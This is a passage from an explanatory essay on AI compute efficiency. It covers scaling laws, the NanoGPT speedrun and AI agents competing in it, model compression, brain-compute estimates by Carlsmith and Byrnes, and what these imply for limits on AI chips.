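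The second change that depends on scale is how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. Researchers at OpenAI advised in 2020 that most extra compute should go into the model. With ten times as much compute, that means making the model about 5.4 times larger and using 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow about equally, so each would grow roughly 3-fold with the same increase in compute. The two recipes are about equally efficient at the scales OpenAI had tested, but the older one wastes more and more compute at larger scales.

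### What the extrapolation rests on

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. The last column of the table gives the number of doublings, as in the comparisons of hardware and software for chess.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
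| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. That gain is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The researchers suggest that better data, better tokens or many small unmeasured improvements could explain the difference, or that their exponents are slightly off.

The exponents are the least certain part of this estimate. The experiments used about 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the curves by a factor of 100,000 or more. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain between 485 and 35,860 if the LSTM's curve must still pass through its measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. Without that constraint, the range is 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in either case, but its size is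 very uncertain.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years finding the best way to scale up Transformers, and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs, so better tuning might shrink the Transformer's lead. Similarly, researchers long considered SGD much worse than Adam, AdamW's predecessor, for training Transformers, until a later study nearly closed the gap with better settings. The figure of 3.7 is also uncertain because it assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

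A single current AI chip can perform 10^16 FLOP in seconds or minutes. For training runs of that size, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, gives a 32-fold gain over the same period, so better chips have probably helped small training runs more than better methods have.

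Yearly rates of algorithmic progress measured against an old method include gains that come only from spending more on compute, so they would slow if spending grew more slowly. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, and the gap between Transformers and LSTMs widens with compute. If mixture-of-experts Transformers were trained with budgets growing at that pace and no new ideas, their gain over an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, while their gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2-fold.

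### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the volunteer race to train a small model quickly, measures progress at a fixed size. According to the project's description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the main track's model has 124 million active parameters and must reach a loss of 3.28 on the FineWeb collection of web text, using one machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. That target comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. A second track starts from a model with 350 million parameters and sets a target of 2.92.

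| Date | Record time | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | 214 seconds | 13 |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31 |
| October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 400 |

METR (2026) classified the 77 speedrun records that 36 contributors had set up to March 2026. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3-fold and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6-fold. The first 20 records mostly applied published research to a program that resembled GPT-2 from 2019.

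Much of the speedrun's rapid early progress was therefore catching up. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach averages the roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. The larger study gives almost the same rate, 1.58-fold a year, for models trained with 10^18 FLOP. Gundlach finds the match suspiciously close, with good reason, because the estimates differ for 2019 to 2023, the period both cover. The larger study implies a 2.85-fold gain over those years and the speedrun a 6.77-fold gain.

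The estimate of 1.6-fold a year holds the training data constant. Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2 matched the original on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the training tokens, partly because the original was trained on the same text many times. Including this reduction would raise the rate to about 2.2-fold a year, though the tenfold figure relies on guesses about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

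Nearly all the time saved since 2024 came from doing less arithmetic. Gundlach attributes only about 1.1-fold to running the same operations faster, because the starting program already used the chips well. Faster execution may have mattered more before then. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate of a total speedup of about 707-fold since 2019 on fixed hardware, including better execution, compared with Gundlach's figure of roughly 75-fold for the fall in cost.

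Gains at this size do not always carry over to larger models. Gundlach found similar improvements at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though they were slightly larger for the small model. The speedrun's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. Others have already scaled, including Muon, a method for adjusting the parameters more efficiently that one contributor introduced in the third record. Muon later helped train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both far larger models.

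The latest record is the least likely to be a general gain. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) used the machine's ordinary processors, which sat mostly idle while the GPUs trained the model, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists which tokens most often follow each short sequence. The model gets the most likely next tokens as hints and learns how much to rely on them. On passages that appear only one to five times in that text, such as an extract from Moby-Dick, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for the record-setting model.

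This cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a larger proportional gain than all the other records since January 2025 combined. Like the tables of reciprocals in the Game Boy Advance ports, it replaces calculation with memory. But the model needs the table whenever it makes a prediction, and the table is built from far more text than the model trains on. The speedup is real on that machine, but it is weak evidence of how much arithmetic a network needs to learn the same things by itself.

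### AI agents in the speedrun

In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether AI agents could reproduce improvements that people had already made. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received one record's program and had to reproduce the next record's improvement. The agents struggled even with hints that described the idea.

By early 2026, the official history listed four records set by AI agents together with a person. METR judged that none of the four contained a deep idea, though the same was true of many recent records by people. One agent, Station, noticed that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug contributors had missed for months.

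METR (2026) later tested six AI models on the speedrun and compared what agents and people achieve for the same money, counting each 1% speedup as roughly $2,500 of human labour. The agents were better value than people only up to a budget of at most $3,000. In most cases, 70 to 90% of the cost came from running the experiments rather than the AI models. METR thinks a better setup would have been cheaper but no more successful.

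Agents have done better on a narrower version of the race, in which contestants may change only the rule for adjusting the parameters and a few related settings, and the score is the number of training steps. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports that two agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 hours of GPU time. They cut the number of steps from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930, a gain of 2%.

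Newer models have gone further. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps in just under nine days. It closed 82% of the gap between the starting program and the human record, which works out to about 2,600 steps.

### Running a model on a small computer

Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, while running it takes about 2. Training a 124-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, and generating one token with it takes about 250 million. At its peak rate, the 18-core server from the matrix experiment would need more than 100 days to train the model and a third of a millisecond to generate a token.

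A small computer can therefore run models that it could not train. Barretto divided the work in the same way for Super Mario 64, using his PC to compute the level's colours once so that the Game Boy Advance would not have to.

Distillation goes further by training a small model on the output of a large one. In ordinary training, the small model learns only which token came next at each position in a text. In distillation, the large model can also provide its probability for every possible next token. After "She poured the tea into the", the original text might continue with "cup", while the large model might give "cup" 60%, "mug" 20% and "pot" 5%. The small model is trained to match all of these probabilities, so it learns much more from each position. Developers who cannot see the probabilities can train the small model on text that the large one has written.

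The resulting model takes little compute to run and is often better than the same network trained only on ordinary text. As with DistilBERT, this saving doesn't count the compute used to train the large model.

Storing parameters at lower precision shrinks a model without removing any of them. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, but four bits are often enough if a group of parameters shares a scale. Suppose four parameters are 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and 0.24, and the scale is 0.05. The computer stores the whole numbers 6, −2, 1 and 5, which stand for 0.30, −0.10, 0.05 and 0.25. Each value is slightly wrong, but a network adds up thousands of such terms, and many of the errors cancel out. The idea resembles Barretto's fixed-point arithmetic. Using fewer bits also reduces the data the computer must fetch from memory, which often limits its speed.

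A hobbyist's machine from 2026 shows how much space using fewer bits per parameter can save. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build* (2026) reports that the developer's 4-bit release takes up 1.56 terabytes, and that the hobbyist used an 865-gigabyte version with less than 3 bits per parameter. This version ran on a home computer with two graphics cards from 2020 and produced 3.11 tokens a second.

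The model is also a mixture of experts, so each token uses only 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, generating 3.11 tokens a second takes about 650 billion FLOP/s. That is less than the peak rate of the 18-core server, so arithmetic did not limit the speed. When the hobbyist moved about half of the model to faster memory, the speed rose by 41% with the same processors and calculation.

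Distillation, low precision, and better training methods and data all help newer small models overtake older large ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about an eighth as many parameters as GPT-3 but easily beats it on general knowledge.

A model can be smaller still if it does only one task. ARC-AGI 1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a Transformer with 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the public test puzzles, a score in the range of those of much larger reasoning models. Training it from scratch and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one H100.

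Its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the network and trained it only on puzzles of this kind, with altered copies as extra examples. They did not use a larger model as a teacher. This took far less compute than training a general model on much of the internet, but the small model can't do anything else. It solved about 17% of ARC-AGI 2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzle.

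## What does emulation imply about the compute human-level AI needs?

Console emulation shows that copying a machine's parts can take far more compute than doing the machine's job. An estimate of the compute human-level AI needs is therefore probably too high if it is based on simulating the brain's neurons, but emulation doesn't give a reliable figure for how much. The excess for a console ranges from about 4-fold to more than 10,000-fold, depending on how closely the emulator copies the hardware, and nobody knows which kind of emulator a simulation of neurons most resembles.

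### The calculator and the console

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI), asked how much compute it would take to run, not train, an AI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes assumed that programmers would have had about three years to make the method efficient after it became widely known.

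Byrnes's main example is a laptop multiplying two numbers. It can do this directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate the thousands of transistors and wires in a pocket calculator's chip as the calculator multiplies them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes vastly longer. Byrnes argues that simulating neurons on a computer is inefficient in the same way. If programmers understood the brain's learning algorithm, they could write it directly for the computer's chip.

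An earlier post by Byrnes, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), uses an example closer to biology. Some groups of neurons produce a steady rhythm. A simple one might be 30 neurons that pass a wave of activity around in a loop. Simulating the group requires tracking every neuron and connection, but one line of code that calculates a sine wave gives the same rhythm.

In December 2025 Byrnes added a Super Nintendo example to the 2023 post. Near's exact emulator had trouble running at full speed on a 3 GHz PC, while rough emulators, Byrnes wrote, ran perfectly well on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s. The ratio of those clock speeds is 120, but the 25 MHz figure fits the older NES, not the Super Nintendo. With the 100 MHz Pentium recommended for ZSNES, a rough Super Nintendo emulator, the ratio is 30.

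Byrnes first estimates the brain's compute at 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s by counting the signals between neurons. He then argues for cutting this about 100-fold, to 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, because programmers would write the algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. He admits that he is stating the 100-fold factor "without justification".

His conclusion does not depend on the cut. He calls 10^14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound", and Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming graphics card has a peak rate of 8.3 × 10^13. He gives a 75% probability that a single gaming PC with this card could run human-level AI at human speed, and 85% that a top gaming PC of 2033 could run it at no less than a fifth of human speed. The comparison with calculators and consoles therefore adds a margin of safety, and the headline figure depends mostly on the count of signals.

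### Counting the brain's signals

The count comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and stresses that the science is far from settled.

Neurons signal to one another with electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a branching fibre to connections called synapses, and at each one it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's main method estimates the compute needed to model these signals in enough detail to match what the brain can do. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the steps:

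1. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. Each neuron spikes about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.
3. A simple model needs about 1 FLOP for each arrival, for example to add the strength of the synapse to a running total. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case synapses do something more complicated. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
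4. Each neuron also has to "decide" whether to fire. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of about 10^11 neurons, this again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks that learning and the brain's other kinds of signalling, such as slower chemical signals, probably fit within the same range.

Byrnes chose the lower end at each step. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15, because the higher figure comes from an unexplained number in a talk and a calculation that rounded up several times. He also prefers 0.1 spikes a second to 1, and thinks 1 FLOP is enough for each spike that arrives at a synapse. In one model of a common type of neuron, the synapses do little more than simple and/or logic, which would take even less compute.

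Carlsmith also estimated the brain's compute by scaling up from parts whose job a computer can already do. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, so it would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match the roughly ten pictures a second that people recognise. Carlsmith guesses that matching people fully might take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, and perhaps 1% of its capacity goes to this kind of recognition, so the task uses 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up", and other choices give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

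A third method uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal computer with that power supply could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. Matching the brain could in principle take more, because the brain may not do anything resembling a FLOP, but several of the experts were confident that the real requirement is far lower.

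The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information, and it has produced conflicting estimates. AI Impacts used a benchmark of communication between processors and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The researcher Paul Christiano compared the brain with a 2017 graphics chip, and his result suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

Weighing all four methods, Carlsmith thinks that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. These are estimates of how much compute would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by looking at an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but you can't tell from that how few would be enough.

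### Could it run on a 1995 PC?

Some people think the minimum is far lower. In a late 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo about how much more existing hardware could do through better software alone, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI said that a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI running on a home computer from 1995, though it might take a hundred or a thousand years to come close.

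A 100 MHz processor that completed one FLOP per cycle would reach 10^8 FLOP/s, a million times less than Byrnes's upper bound. Yudkowsky gave no calculation, and Byrnes knew of no written justification. Yudkowsky did explain why he distrusts estimates based on the brain. He argued that people know in detail how brains and AI chips use energy, and that the two amounts differ so much, and arise so differently, that neither is a guide to the other. He expects the same to be true of compute once people understand how AGI works.

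Byrnes cites an objection to the 286 claim and finds it plausible. A robot that catches a ball has to process pictures in real time, and a 286 would be too slow to do even a few operations per pixel. Suppose each picture is 320 by 240 pixels in shades of grey, and the program does very simple image processing, with nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel. On a 286 a multiplication takes about 13 cycles and an addition about 7, so each pixel takes 180 cycles. At 12.5 MHz, one picture takes 1.1 seconds. The program needs about three pictures to work out the ball's path, which would take about 3.3 seconds, and the ball would land before then.

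The calculation rules out that program, but a better one could find the thrower by checking one pixel in 16, which takes about 70 milliseconds, and then process only the area around the ball in detail. One programmer reports that this kind of cropping took a tracking program from 8 frames a second at full processor load to 30 frames a second at 5% load, a 75-fold saving. The objection is like calculating that a Game Boy Advance is too slow for an ordinary translation of Super Mario 64. That was correct, but programmers still got a version running by using a different method.

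The memory limit is harder to avoid. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, and Byrnes doubts that this is enough to hold what a person knows about the world. The chip is also too slow to work things out each time instead of storing them.

At the other extreme, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the compute AI will need to match people, five years after somebody first demonstrates such AI. Byrnes thinks this is at least 3,000 times too high. He suggests that the forecasters may have assumed no important new algorithms, and that their test was easier than his. A huge language model might pass their test by brute force without being able to do von Neumann's kind of science.

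### Memory and idle connections

FLOP/s also does not measure how fast a computer can move data. Carlsmith assumes the machine has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, and warns that the estimates alone do not show which real computers would be enough.

Byrnes thinks memory is no obstacle, because an adult brain may store only about 10 gigabytes. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge language models also have, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. GPT-3's parameters might compress to 100 gigabytes, and he guesses that GPT-3 contains 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. That implies 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and 10 for all of it. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

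Ten gigabytes spread over 10^14 synapses is about 0.001 bits per synapse, which seems far too little. Byrnes attributes this to synapses calculating as well as storing information. If the brain uses one fact in 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses for it.

A reader objected that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, because nobody knew whether a 2022 language model held all the information that human language ability requires. Jacob Cannell, who writes about the brain and AI hardware, argued that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics cards, mainly for their memory. According to Byrnes, Cannell also thinks that a compressed store of knowledge takes more compute to use, so an AI cannot have both small memory and few FLOP.

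In June 2024 Byrnes corrected the estimate, raising his limit to 100 gigabytes. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Even as well-compressed text, those books would take up about 3 gigabytes, and Peek also memorised phone books, which compress badly. The new limit exceeds the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and reading all 100 gigabytes would take a tenth of a second even at the card's full speed. Byrnes kept his 75% and 85% figures because he expects a program to need only a small part of its knowledge at any moment.

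Byrnes also conceded that he had confused how much information a brain uses with how much it can hold. A learning system may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely hypotheses until the evidence favours one of them. This would explain why developers often get a better small model by distilling a large one than by training the small one directly.

Another reader challenged the figure of 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. A graphics card approaches its peak rate only on dense calculations, where nearly all the numbers matter and the card can reuse each one many times after fetching it. Most neurons in the brain are silent at any moment, and each connects to a tiny fraction of the others, so a grid of all possible connections is mostly zeros. The reader estimated that a card would have to process 10^15 entries 100 times a second, which is 10^17 FLOP/s. Fetching the data would be a separate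 bottleneck, requiring about 100 cards by itself.

The same reader argued that sparse wiring lets the brain do more with each FLOP. Byrnes doubted this because he estimated that GPT-3 gets more thinking out of each FLOP than the brain does.

A third reader multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses and 1,000 updates a second to get 6.8 × 10^16 operations a second. Byrnes replied that a programmer needn't copy the brain's wiring. For example, where the brain represents something by a scattered set of active neurons, a program could use a serial number. The reader's total also assumes that every synapse is updated every millisecond, whether or not a signal arrives. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, the same synapses receive only 7 × 10^12 to 7 × 10^13 signals a second. A program could do work only when a signal arrives, much as mGBA draws a whole line at once unless the processor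 interferes. However, graphics cards are much worse than ordinary processors at calculations that depend on irregular events.

The table compares the estimates, assuming that each card reaches its peak rate.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | RTX 4090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1995 home computer | about 10^8 | about a millionth |
| Byrnes, after the 100-fold cut | 10^11 to 10^12 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10^14 | 1.2 |
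| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 12 |
| Reader's estimate for dense hardware | 10^17 | 1,200 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 | 3,600 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 12 million |

### Are computers worse than brains or better?

The disagreement is partly about whether human-level AI needs more compute than the brain or less. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used the brain to forecast when AGI would arrive. One of her estimates multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain by the 10^9 seconds a person takes to grow up, giving 10^24 FLOP. She then multiplied by about 1,000, reasoning that machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

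Byrnes thinks this counts the same inefficiency twice. At 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, a computer doing 10^15 FLOP/s draws 200 kilowatts, which is already 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Carlsmith's figure is in FLOP, which measures a computer's operations, so it already includes the computation a chip needs to do a neuron's work. Byrnes would therefore apply a factor far below 1 after a few years of optimisation. A factor of 1/100 would be 100,000 times smaller than Cotra's 1,000.

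Cotra's factor also had little to do with AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph notes that she based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have produced much the same factor 20 years earlier or later, however good the algorithms were at the time.

By 2026, some of the forecast could be checked. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's view of AI as a steady build-up of compute held up well, and that her estimates of the compute AGI needs fit how far AI seems to have come and how far it seems to have left to go. Her date, in the 2050s, now looks far too late, mainly because she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year and they improved by about 200%. Once her other errors are included, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead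 of the 3.6-fold implied by her forecast and a later version of it, a difference of more than 200-fold over five years.

How far AI seems to have to go is a weak test of the brain-based estimates, though. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that estimating the compute AGI needs is the hard part, and mentions that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo improved Cotra's model mainly by replacing the brain comparisons with his own estimate.

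### Testing the analogy on a console

People know exactly how a console works, so it can be used to test the method of estimating compute by counting parts. Suppose somebody who didn't understand the NES estimated its compute from its transistors. Checking every transistor at every clock tick would take about 560 billion checks a second. NESticle did roughly the same job as the NES on a PC with perhaps 25 million cycles a second, about 22,000 times fewer. Counting only the transistors that change would lower the estimate, but if one in a hundred changed at each tick, it would still be more than 200 times too high. Carlsmith also mentions this possibility as one reason the brain estimates could be too high.

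But the synapse count leaves out much more detail than a transistor count does. It ignores the molecules inside a synapse and counts each arriving signal as one or a few FLOP. That makes it closer to cycle-accurate emulation, which imitates what each chip does without following its transistors. Going from cycle-accurate to rough emulation saves much less compute than going from transistor-level to rough emulation. On the same PC, Snes9x ran a Super Nintendo game about four times as fast as more accurate emulators did, and the 3 GHz PC on which Near's exact emulator struggled had 30 times the clock speed of the one recommended for ZSNES. Byrnes's factor of 100 falls between the savings from these two starting levels, so console emulation neither confirms it nor rules it out.

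Shortcuts also worked on consoles because programmers knew what the parts were for. UltraHLE could send a Nintendo 64 game's triangles to the PC's graphics card because its programmers knew that the microcode drew triangles, and anyone could check the result by looking at the screen. The rhythm of 30 neurons is similarly easy to replace because its output is a known curve. Nobody has a comparable description of what most of the brain does. According to Carlsmith, scientists cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs during live behaviour, and often do not know what a group of cells does.

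A simplified emulation can leave out functions without anyone noticing. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations a second would reproduce the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, assuming that it detects edges and motion. Later research found that the retina also anticipates movement, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict its output use something like 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times more. Moravec's version resembles the emulators that seemed to run Air Strike Patrol correctly because nobody had noticed that the plane's shadow was missing. The networks may use more compute than necessary, so the real requirement could lie anywhere between the two figures.

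This objection affects Byrnes's estimate less than it may seem to, because the estimate assumes that people already understand the algorithm. The objection is still a reason to doubt that they soon will. An AI also doesn't have to imitate the brain. Developers can test a model on the tasks they want it to do, just as a fan who compiles recovered source code can check the result against the original game. But the fan can compare every byte, and no test of general intelligence is that complete.

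Emulators are also poor evidence that human-level AI could run on less compute than the brain uses. Even the less accurate ones needed a PC with a faster clock than the console's, because they had to execute the console's instructions. An AI written for a graphics card would be more like a port, and only ports ran on slower machines than the console. Those ports usually showed less detail, as Super Mario 64 does on the Game Boy Advance.

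An AI could leave things out in the same way, such as a sense of smell, but Byrnes thinks dropping such abilities would cut the compute needed by only a factor of about 2. To run on a 1995 PC, an AI would have to use a million times less compute than his upper bound, and no port of a console game has saved nearly that much.

Chess allows a comparison with the brain. By the earlier estimate, a modern chess program needs about 68 million instructions a second to play at Kasparov's level, about 15 million times less than the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks would match a whole brain. Byrnes quotes Christiano as saying in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess far better than people do. Christiano also thought it conceivable that an AI about as smart as a crow, but designed for science, could outcompete people at science. However, chess has exact rules and a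 clear winner, so programmers could tune their programs over millions of games. The whole-brain figure also covers everything Kasparov's brain was doing besides playing chess.

How much waste remains in the brain depends partly on how long evolution has been tuning it. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes a frontier where improving one property of a design means giving up another. A young field of engineering starts far from this frontier, so early improvements sacrifice almost nothing, but a mature field has to make trade-offs. For example, Super Mario 64 was among the first games of its kind, and Kaze Emanuar's work on it improved both speed and graphics. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision, but people have been doing science for only a few centuries. Byrnes therefore expects the brain to be further from the best design for science than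 for seeing, but he is unsure how much compute this would save.

### What today's models use

Language models allow a more direct comparison because they already do things that people do. Byrnes compared GPT-3 with the parts of the cortex that handle language. If those parts make up a tenth of the cortex, and the whole cortex uses 10^14 FLOP/s, then they use 3 × 10^12 FLOP for a thought that takes 0.3 seconds. He estimated that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much.

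That figure is probably too low. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the pass takes about 10^12 FLOP, which cuts GPT-3's advantage to about 3-fold. A reader who made a similar correction concluded that GPT-3 and the brain are roughly equal, given how uncertain the brain estimate is. Treating one token as one thought is also little more than a guess.

Kimi K3, a 2026 model, gives a clearer result. On a hobbyist's home computer, it produced 3.11 tokens a second, a little over two words, which is close to the pace of ordinary speech. This took about 6.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, around 150 times less than Byrnes's upper bound and 1,500 times less than Carlsmith's central figure. The computation would use less than 1% of an RTX 4090's peak rate. But even the heavily compressed version of the model takes up 865 gigabytes, 36 times the card's memory. This suggests Cannell was right to worry about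 memory, at least for models built like Kimi K3.

A model that generates text as fast as a person speaks does not necessarily match a person's work, because models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If a model wrote 100 tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, it would need 6.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s to answer at a speaking pace, which is close to the card's full capacity. Companies have not published the figures needed to do the same calculation for the strongest closed models.

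Those models also bear on Byrnes's main doubt, which was that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale. He thought this was the most likely way he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. In 2023 he was quite confident that AI at von Neumann's level would need important new ideas. By late 2026, language models had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and computer science, and their developers had reached that point mainly by scaling up and refining an existing approach. The compute these models use is an upper bound on what such work requires, and the actual requirement is probably much lower.

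### Limits on AI chips

The amount of compute human-level AI needs matters to governments that want to control AI by limiting access to chips. If it needs 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, running one copy takes about 3,600 gaming cards, and a regulator could hope to find a data centre of that size. If a single card is enough, the limits come too late, because by early 2023 Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly to individuals. Better software would also reduce the number of cards needed. If the compute needed to run a given model fell 3-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, 3,600 cards would shrink to one in about seven and a half years. Yudkowsky thought that governments in control of all AI training chips could cope with a 44-fold improvement over seven years, but that after a change of method as large as deep learning they would have to control individual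 graphics cards. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) Byrnes guesses that a new method could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence with 30 person-years of research or less, which would leave regulators little time to react. Limits on training are more promising, because training a current model takes vastly more compute than running it. But they protect only against people who have to train their own models, and Byrnes expects the parameters of finished models to leak eventually.
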